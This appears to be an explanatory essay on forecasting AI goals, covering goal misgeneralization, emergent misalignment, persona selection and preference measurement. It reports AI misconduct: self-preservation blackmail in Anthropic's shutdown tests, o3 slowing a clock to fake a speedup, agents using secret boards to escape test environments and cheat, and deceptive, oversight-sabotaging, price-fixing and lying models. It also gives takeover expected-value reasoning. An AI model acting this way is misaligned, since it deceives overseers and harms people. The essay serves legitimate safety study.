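A proxy goal matches the intended goal during training but can differ from it elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced one in a video game where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese can normally be anywhere, but they always put it in the top-right corner while training a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes. The network became good at reaching the cheese. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

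Nothing was wrong with the reward, which the mouse earned only by reaching the cheese. But other rules would have earned just as much. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, compares three:

- Go to the cheese.
- Go to the top-right corner, and get the cheese once you are there.
- Go to the cheese if it is in the top-right corner, and otherwise avoid it.

The training record can't tell us which of these the mouse learned. Suppose we begin with some odds on the corner rule against the cheese rule. Each maze multiplies those odds by

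(probability of the mouse's behavior under the corner rule) / (probability under the cheese rule) = 1

because both rules predict the same behavior. After 100,000 mazes, the odds are exactly where they started. Something else has to break the tie, such as which rule the network finds simpler. Kokotajlo says that predicting this is "more an art than a science (if even that)".

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They distinguish it from incompetence by asking whether a path across a grid is better explained by a walker heading for a particular square or by one just reacting to whatever is in front of it. The first explanation had a probability of 99.99% for a walker that always went to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for one that had memorized a single route and otherwise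 wandered at random. An incompetent AI might have an accident, but one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal could do far more damage.

The proxies in their other games were sometimes hard to guess. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue the color more than the shape. Another agent came to behave as if it wanted keys for their own sake, although it earned rewards only for opening chests. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures at the top of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

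Even one small agent can learn two different proxies for its intended goal. In the game CoinRun, the player runs right to reach a coin that in training is always next to the end wall. One part of the network chooses moves and another estimates how much reward is coming. The estimate was highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues let the player pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times. The part that estimates reward had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the part that chooses moves had learned to go right, so it is hard to say what the agent's goal was.

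A little variety in training can prevent much of this. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere. The mouse needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

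These fixes are easy once somebody knows what the proxy is, but the developers of an AGI would need situations that separate the intended goal from proxies they hadn't thought of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the cheese maze to study a more automatic approach, searching for training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that always ran to the corner would do badly in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, so its training would soon include more of them. However, the search can only find situations that the training environment can produce.

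### Squirrels and sugar

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue from how evolution shaped animals. Squirrels hide nuts because squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters. They probably don't know that winter is coming or that the nuts will feed them. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes, and hid nuts as part of a plan to do so, would need a far more sophisticated brain. Evolution found the instinct first because it was easier to find. The instinct doesn't work especially well, and a few studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

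People are in a similar position. Sweet food tended to be nutritious, and nutrition helped our ancestors have children, so they evolved a taste for sweetness. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproduction. This worked until people learned to make food that was sweeter than anything in nature and bad for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training will give AIs goals their makers didn't intend, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. They point out that developers wanted models to be helpful, but models often earned good scores for praising the user, and some ended up with something like an impulse to flatter. Such a model may keep agreeing with a user who is losing touch with reality. Even an AI that made long-term plans and had no impulses could learn the wrong goal, because the training data fits "make the human say you're being helpful"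 as well as it fits being helpful. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that we would die as a side effect.

The argument gives stronger reason to expect proxies than to think that nobody can predict them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that models are learning to seek approval "just as theory has predicted for decades". Someone who knew what our ancestors ate could probably have predicted that we would like sugar. Predicting diet cola, which has the sweetness without the calories, would have been much harder. Likewise, we may be able to identify an AI's proxy goal while the AI is weak, but have little idea how it would pursue that goal once it could invent new ways to do so.

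The analogy also depends on timing. Our ancestors had to eat long before any of them could understand nutrition, so evolution could not attach their appetites to a concept of nutrition. A language model has concepts of nutrition and human welfare before post-training starts, so its developers have a better target than evolution had.

### Breeding instead of evolution

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls natural selection a weak analogy for training and suggests animal breeding instead, because developers can deliberately shape what they are training. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably turn out that way, at least across the range of abilities people have now. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

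*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders choose their animals' environments, as developers choose what a model reads and practices. According to a summary of Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had none to eat. Developers, by contrast, can penalize an unwanted taste when they see an AI develop one.

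Breeding also weakens the argument that AIs will be as selfish as evolved creatures. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that aliens would plausibly share some of our vices, because natural selection is intensely competitive and produces altruism only under certain conditions. But a breeder can allow only friendly animals to reproduce.

But breeders can select only for what they notice. People bred Dalmatians for their spotted coats, and the breed is unusually prone to deafness, partly because of the genes that make the coat white. A puppy that is deaf in one ear can seem healthy. Similarly, developers might reward an AI for being friendly without noticing some other trait that came with it.

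Dogs also can't work out what the breeder wants and fake it, as a schemer would. Christiano accepts that, at some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would do this. The breeding analogy is therefore most useful for AIs that can't yet do so. These probably include the AIs from which developers will learn the most about what works, but they may not include a superintelligence.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

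Researchers can train a language model to do one narrow thing and see what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

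Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and tried eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they wrote 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. They fine-tuned models on these answers, asked them 44 unrelated questions, and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but the correct answers did not. A model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

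The effect also occurs when a model isn't trained to copy bad answers. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning in which the only signal was a higher score for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. A score contains very little information, so the model must already have had something that the score could strengthen.

Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks this activity down into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning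 models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

A possible explanation is that a model learns about many characters from human text, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Training on bad car advice can either teach the model thousands of separate mistakes or lead it to act like a character who would make them. The second is easier, and such a character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as banks.

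Later experiments support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Turning up one feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

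A developer who planned only to teach a model bad car advice would have predicted its values poorly, but better evidence could improve the forecast. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage affected some questions much more than others, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which. Wang and colleagues mixed good answers with bad ones and found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% were bad. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

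The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model trained on it was more likely to keep writing insecure code.

All these experiments used deliberately bad data, which developers try to avoid. A more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job. Todd mentions an OpenAI model, o3, that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead slowed the computer's clock by a factor of a thousand. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

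### What carried over from Claude's lessons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good lessons, like bad ones, can spread. The work was done at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Each test gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

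The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then trained it on newly generated answers in which the AI explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens, reduced the rate to about 1%.

Another set of training examples looked much less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so it had no goal of its own to protect and nobody to blackmail. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of scenarios, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behavior.

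The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Both sets of answers had the same purpose, so a forecaster who knew only what the developers intended could not have predicted which would work.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved admirably. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. This was a fairly gentle test, because much of a model's reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks instead. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment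 failures*, a report on another project, acknowledges that it did not test whether improvements survive extensive training on other tasks.

Other lessons did not generalize beyond situations like those in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

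Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods in a limited range of situations, and they can't rule out others in which Claude would do harm. They also don't believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. According to a comment on Todd's article, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used secret message boards for months to look for ways to break out of their closed test environment and cheat on the tests. The commenter's explanation is that completing tasks had become a goal in itself, which OpenAI presumably never intended.

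### Which motives training would favor

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) proposes a more general way to predict what training will produce. It treats an AI as a collection of patterns of thought that compete for influence over its behavior. Training strengthens a pattern when the behavior it causes scores well. To predict which patterns will end up with the most influence, we ask which ones cause high-scoring behavior and how likely each was to arise in the first place.

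Suppose a coding agent has to pass ten tests, but one is faulty and only incorrect code can pass it. Four agents with different motives might respond as follows.

| What the agent wants | Tests passed in training | Likely behavior after release |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works | 9 | Writes code that works |
| A high score | 10 | Looks for whatever scores well |
| Power in the long run | 10 | Weakens human oversight when it can |
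| Several narrow things, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader | 10 | Depends on which narrow things they are |

The developers intended the first motive, but the agent with that motive is the only one that loses a point on the faulty test. The agent that wants power is a schemer, so it passes too. Mallen and Shlegeris call an agent that wants a high score a fitness-seeker, and a mixture of narrow motives a kludge.

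A lower score doesn't have to eliminate the intended motive, because it might have started well ahead. Suppose that before this training the intended motive has a 70% chance of ending up in charge and the other three have 10% each. If the lost points halve its weight, its chance becomes

35 / (35 + 10 + 10 + 10) ≈ 54%

so it is still the most likely. Real training also stops long before an AI's behavior is perfect. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably never try some of the cheats that would have scored well, and training can't strengthen a behavior that never occurs.

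In the model, developers can improve their chances by repairing the faulty test or by changing the instructions so that passing it counts as doing what they asked. If they change the instructions, an agent that wants to follow them no longer loses the point.

In a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that motives matter even when they lead to identical behavior in training. Models that cheat on tests may do so because they want high scores, or because they have picked up a few bad habits. More capable models with the same bad habits would probably keep cheating in familiar ways, while ones that wanted high scores might find new ways to get them.

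The behavioral selection model organizes the possibilities well, but much of the answer depends on starting odds that it doesn't supply. Mallen also says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives.

### Six guesses about an imaginary AI

Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast*, from April 2025, forecasts the goals of Agent-3, an imaginary AI that can do all the work of a human research engineer. Its developer trains it mostly on tasks such as coding, and partly to follow a written specification of how it should behave. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave their own estimates of how likely each of six kinds of goal was to feature prominently in its behavior.

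| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement, such as a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or useful means such as power that have become ends | 50% | 80% | 50% |
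| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% (260%, 250% and 250%) because an AI can have several prominent goals at once. Kokotajlo therefore expects to find 2.6 of the six on average, and the other forecasters expect 2.5.

An AI could learn an unintended version of its specification through ordinary training. Suppose the specification tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 starts reasoning about whether its employer should slow down. This would take time away from its tasks, so training would favor an interpretation of "humanity's best interests" that interferes less with its work. As an example of a proxy goal, Kokotajlo imagines an AI trained on thousands of computer games. Years of raising scores might lead it to value high scores for their own sake, and a counter added to its office chat program would then distract it from its work.

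"Something else" includes goals from science fiction about AIs and goals that Agent-3 reaches by moral reasoning. It would also cover any goals that post-training adds beyond those of the character a model plays. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training adds such goals.

An AI could also follow different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo describes an AI that pursues high scores 95% of the time but obeys the specification whenever it clearly forbids something. All three forecasters put the chance of some arrangement like this at 80% or more. Anyone who tested such an AI only on clear prohibitions would think it always followed the specification.

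They disagree most about whether reinforcement would be a prominent goal, which Kokotajlo thinks is 50% likely and Larsen 5%. To move Larsen to 50%, evidence would have to be 19 times as likely if reinforcement were a prominent goal as if it weren't. The argument for the higher figure is that an AI with any other goal would sometimes score less than it could have, and training would correct it each time until it cared mainly about the score. But conflicts between the AI's goal and the score might be too rare to matter, and training doesn't go on forever. Dopamine reinforces people's behavior throughout their lives, yet few people care only about that reinforcement. Christiano, who is otherwise quite worried about AI, shares Drexler's view that training with reward doesn't generally make an AI want reward.

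Kokotajlo suggests that developers could test an AI by offering it a large reward for doing something its specification plainly forbids. An AI that cared only about reward would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train this tendency out of it. An AI that wanted to keep its influence after release would refuse, and so would a humane one.

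## Whether an AI inherits human values from human text

Bostrom's second route to predicting a superintelligence's motives is inheritance, which relies on copying a particular person. A simulation of a kind nurse's brain might keep the nurse's values even after upgrades made it far cleverer. But Bostrom warns that the copying, the upgrades or running for a long time could corrupt those values.

Nobody has built a general-purpose AI by copying a human brain. Language models instead learn from what people wrote. This text contains far more human material than one brain does, but it doesn't carry a single person's values. It may include a nurse's letters, but also ransom notes, war memoirs and parish council minutes. To predict a model's values from this text, we need to know which of these people's values the model's will resemble.

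### Learning every part, then playing one

A model that predicts human text has to predict how people behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its post-training. In a story the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what an ambitious man might do about it. The paper calls a character that a model can simulate this way a persona.

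A model can act as a crude assistant before any post-training if researchers show it a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and let it predict the assistant's next reply. One early version put 14 sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training then adjusts the model so that this character, the Assistant, gives the answers developers prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mainly selects and refines a character the model could already play.

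To predict the effect of a training example, forecasters can ask what sort of character would have given that answer. For example, developers who want a model to keep its instructions private could train it to reply that it can't discuss them, as an honest character might, or to lie and say it has none.

Suppose the model starts with a 90% chance that the Assistant is honest and a 10% chance that it is a liar. An honest character would tell this lie 5% of the time and a liar 45% of the time. After one training example with the lie in it,

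chance of a liar = (0.1 × 0.45) / (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 50%

and a second example raises the chance to 90%. An honest character and a liar are about equally likely to reply "I can't discuss that", so training on this reply leaves the chance at 10%. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the view that it does is somewhat too strong. But the same reasoning explains why bad car advice could turn GPT-4o into a character who suggests robbing banks.

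The characters a model can play include the AIs in human stories. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to hide its wish to make paperclips. It is very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal, and the model more likely picked it up from people's writing about dangerous AI. Philosophers chose paperclips as an example of a goal with nothing human about it, and models now inherit that example from human text. Developers can also use this effect to improve a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

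An AI that takes after people may also take on their faults. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Anyone who has read about price-fixing cartels could have thought of this behavior. If the persona account is right, dangerous motives in AIs will mostly be ones we recognize, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Forecasters could then focus mainly on goals that people have or write about, which are far fewer than all possible goals.

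### Whether the character is all there is

Some evidence for the persona account comes from models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern in this activity that runs from the Assistant at one end to very different characters at the other, with helpful, professional characters near the Assistant. The pattern already exists before post-training. When researchers pushed models towards the other end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AIs. This evidence may be one-sided, because researchers can probably recognize concepts inherited from human text more easily than anything a model learned from scratch in post-training.

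The account is most useful to a forecaster if the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. On one view, the model is like an operating system and the Assistant is like a program running on it. The operating system has no goals, so understanding the Assistant is enough to predict the system's behavior. On the opposite view, the model is an alien creature, which researchers call a shoggoth, and the Assistant is a mask it wears for its own reasons. On views in between, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters until it found one the user liked. None of the characters would have the goal of keeping the user there, but the system as a whole would behave as if it had that goal.

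A coin-toss test suggests that the Assistant's preferences can also affect how the model predicts a user's words. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant answering a probability question about dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to predict the user's next word. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task. Before post-training, it had typically given each result about 50%.

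The result is evidence against the view that the model is a neutral simulator, which should have no preference about how someone else's coin lands. But the preference it showed was one the Assistant was already known to have, so the result is not much evidence that the model has alien values hidden behind the Assistant persona.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think the character accounts for most of a model's goals. Post-training may teach a model little that is new, and reusing a character is an easy way to learn what it does teach, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. But networks with no prior training have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so training can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without a human character to build on. The more reinforcement learning developers add, the less they can rely on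 a model inheriting human values. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona account becoming less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

If models have inherited preferences, researchers should be able to measure them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only A or B. Because answers can vary, the researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders.

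They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their method, an outcome's utility is not a fixed number but varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures how much it varies. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose a model picks the parrot over property rights 84 times out of 100. An average of 1 for the parrot and 0 for property rights, with a variance of 0.5 each, would fit:

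Φ( (1 − 0) / √(0.5 + 0.5) ) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

Comparing only two options can't show whether a model's preferences are coherent, because some gap in utility will fit any percentage. Adding a third option makes coherence testable. If the model also picks property rights over some third outcome 84% of the time, that outcome gets an average of −1 (with the same variance), and the model should pick the parrot over it Φ(2) ≈ 98% of the time. If it usually picks the third outcome over the parrot, its preferences are circular and no utilities will fit them.

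A model that chose at random would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found them less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Larger models' choices were also easier to predict from the fitted utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

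Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other findings were more reassuring. For example, larger models tended to choose against gaining power by force.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) studied how much such answers depend on the way researchers ask. It retested the comparison of nationalities by giving GPT-4o the same countries with two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again ranked some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. In a survey of social attitudes, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often moved a model's answers by more than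 the typical difference between the people of two countries.

The retest doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. A prejudiced employer would also tick "No preference" on a form, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model's answers might not reveal a bias if it were asked directly. But a forced choice can make a trivial preference look strong, just as someone made to call a coin toss may always say heads without caring about heads. If the model breaks ties the same way each time, the method will record a firm preference. Expressing that preference as a ratio of ten lives to one gives it a weight that it may never have in practice.

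### Whether the preferences do anything

A stronger test is whether a model will work for what it says it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the measurement with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were coherent.

The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. The outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three other models judged pairs of entries, one written for each kind of outcome, without being told which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable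 from chance.

The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2%. Consequences could also matter, since an entry written for a prize that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no prize.

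The models seemed to respond to instructions and to obvious harm, but not to their own rankings of outcomes. Those rankings could still be a kind of value, just as a good surgeon can dislike a patient and still operate on him as carefully as on anyone else. But someone who knew only a model's rankings would have predicted its work badly.

Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted with a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation, which suggests that some preferences do affect effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models appeared more concerned about their partners and the environment in simple questionnaires than in strategic games. Differences like this are a reason to doubt predictions made by asking an AI about its values, as is the possibility that the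 model recognizes a test.

### Values in ordinary conversations

Researchers can avoid artificial questions by studying how models respond to real users. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (*Values in the Wild*, 2025) took 700,000 anonymized conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment. Another copy of Claude then labeled the values in each. For example, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

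Claude expressed 3,307 different values in these conversations. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Many others depended on the subject, such as historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events and healthy boundaries in relationship advice. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, mostly when the user wanted help with something harmful. Rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" probably came from conversations in which users had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

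The most common values are those of a conscientious employee, and they fit Anthropic's training of Claude. We can infer little about terminal goals from them, since a waiter can be helpful, clear and professional because he likes people or because he needs the tips. In about a fifth of supportive conversations, Claude also repeated a value that the user had expressed, and Huang and colleagues couldn't say whether this was tact or flattery. A model trained to be helpful may also too readily label another copy's answers as helpful, although human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked.

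Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), covered 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. It condensed the earlier list of values to 339 and looked for values that tended to appear together. This gave four scales: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution. The scales captured only 15% of the variation, and The Decoder points out that this was the variation left after adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

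The models differed slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If each model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, so it would take many conversations to tell the two apart.

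Claude's responses also differed by language. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people with the same business plan could get different impressions of how good it was. We might expect this if models inherit manners along with language, since polite feedback in one language can sound evasive in another. But Anthropic doesn't yet know which features of the training data are responsible, and it's also possible that post-training just works better in languages with more data.

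### Why models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent and have more similar utilities, even when different companies made them. Other studies found similarities in what models write. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that 105 models tended to settle on the same one-word answers.

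Intelligence and goals seem to be correlated in these models, at least on this measure, because the more intelligent models agree more. This is evidence against the claim that the two are uncorrelated in the AIs people actually build. It doesn't contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that large models' utilities converge because the models have learned more from pretraining text that largely overlaps, so the correlation needn't mean that intelligence leads to particular values. Similarly, if every pupil in a class has the same history textbook, the best pupils will give more similar answers than the worst because they have learned the book better. If the book has the date of a battle wrong, the best pupils will agree on the wrong date. It is hard to believe, for example, that GPT-4o had discovered a moral truth when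 it valued Japanese and American lives differently.

Researchers disagree about how much of the similarity between models' answers comes from pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that the first stage of post-training could reveal and amplify similar answers but not introduce them. They could also get similar answers from models with no post-training just by rewording the prompt. *The One-Word Census* cites other work that attributes the similarity to later stages, in which training on people's preferences reduces the variety of a model's answers. Either way, the cause is something the models share. The similarity may increase, since new models learn from web text that is increasingly written by older models.

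To separate the effects of intelligence from those of shared data, researchers would have to change one while holding the other fixed. Mazeika and colleagues did something close to this when they retrained a model to have the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell, and its new preferences carried over to situations that weren't in the training. If its intelligence had determined its preferences, the retraining should have been much harder.

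Shared causes also mean that many models provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the results from 23 models have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their average is only about as informative as

23 / (1 + 22 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent models. This matters less to someone forecasting the next language model, which will probably share the same data and methods and so may well have similar preferences. It matters a great deal to someone forecasting an AGI built in some other way.

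### Strange motives that never cause trouble

Yudkowsky and Soares expect even AIs trained on human text to develop alien motives, and they think this would make a superintelligence disastrous for us. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AIs with alien motives might still be safe.

He isn't sure the motives will be alien, partly because models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task or avoiding harm. He also complains that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times a model behaves well in a new situation as evidence that it is easy. Still, he finds it quite plausible that if we really understood today's models, their motives would turn out to be strange.

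Carlsmith compares such models with image-recognition programs, which don't see cats the way we do and can be fooled by altered images that would never fool a person. These programs are still reliable enough for most jobs, because such images seldom turn up. In the same way, an AI's motives can differ from ours in some imaginable cases, as long as they lead to safe behavior in the cases the AI meets, especially those where it could do serious damage.

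Whether that is enough depends on how many such cases there are. Suppose an AI with alien motives would take one in 100,000 real opportunities to escape human control. The chance that it ever takes one is about 1% if it gets 1,000 opportunities, but it almost certainly will if it gets a million.

The standard is also lower because Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power, not one that we could trust to run the universe, which would need almost perfect values. He thinks the refusal should come from motives about actions instead of outcomes. An AI with such motives would refuse to lie even to prevent five later lies, much as the pacifist abstainer refused to bomb the militias. It could still spend years making a company profitable if told to, but it would do so because following the instruction involved it.

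Any wish for power then has to compete with the AI's other motives. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, counts breaking its rules as a loss of 20 and counts a failed attempt as a loss of 30. With a 10% chance of success, it expects

0.1 × 100 − 20 − 0.9 × 30 = −37

from trying, so it doesn't try. With a 99% chance, it expects

0.99 × 100 − 20 − 0.01 × 30 = 78.7

and it does. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over will be nearly free, as in the second case. For AIs of intermediate ability, he hopes that developers can restrict the opportunities enough to stay in the first. He doesn't extend this confidence to AIs much smarter than we are. Relying on their strange drives to make them refuse power seems to him "extremely dangerous", and he would want to move on from that situation quickly.

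### Imitation or results

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI). His argument starts from what a superintelligence would have to be able to do. It is not a counting argument, since he agrees that ruthlessness would be a strange thing to expect of a random mind. But an AI that could found companies and run them for years, or invent new sciences, wouldn't be choosing its actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds the ones that work.

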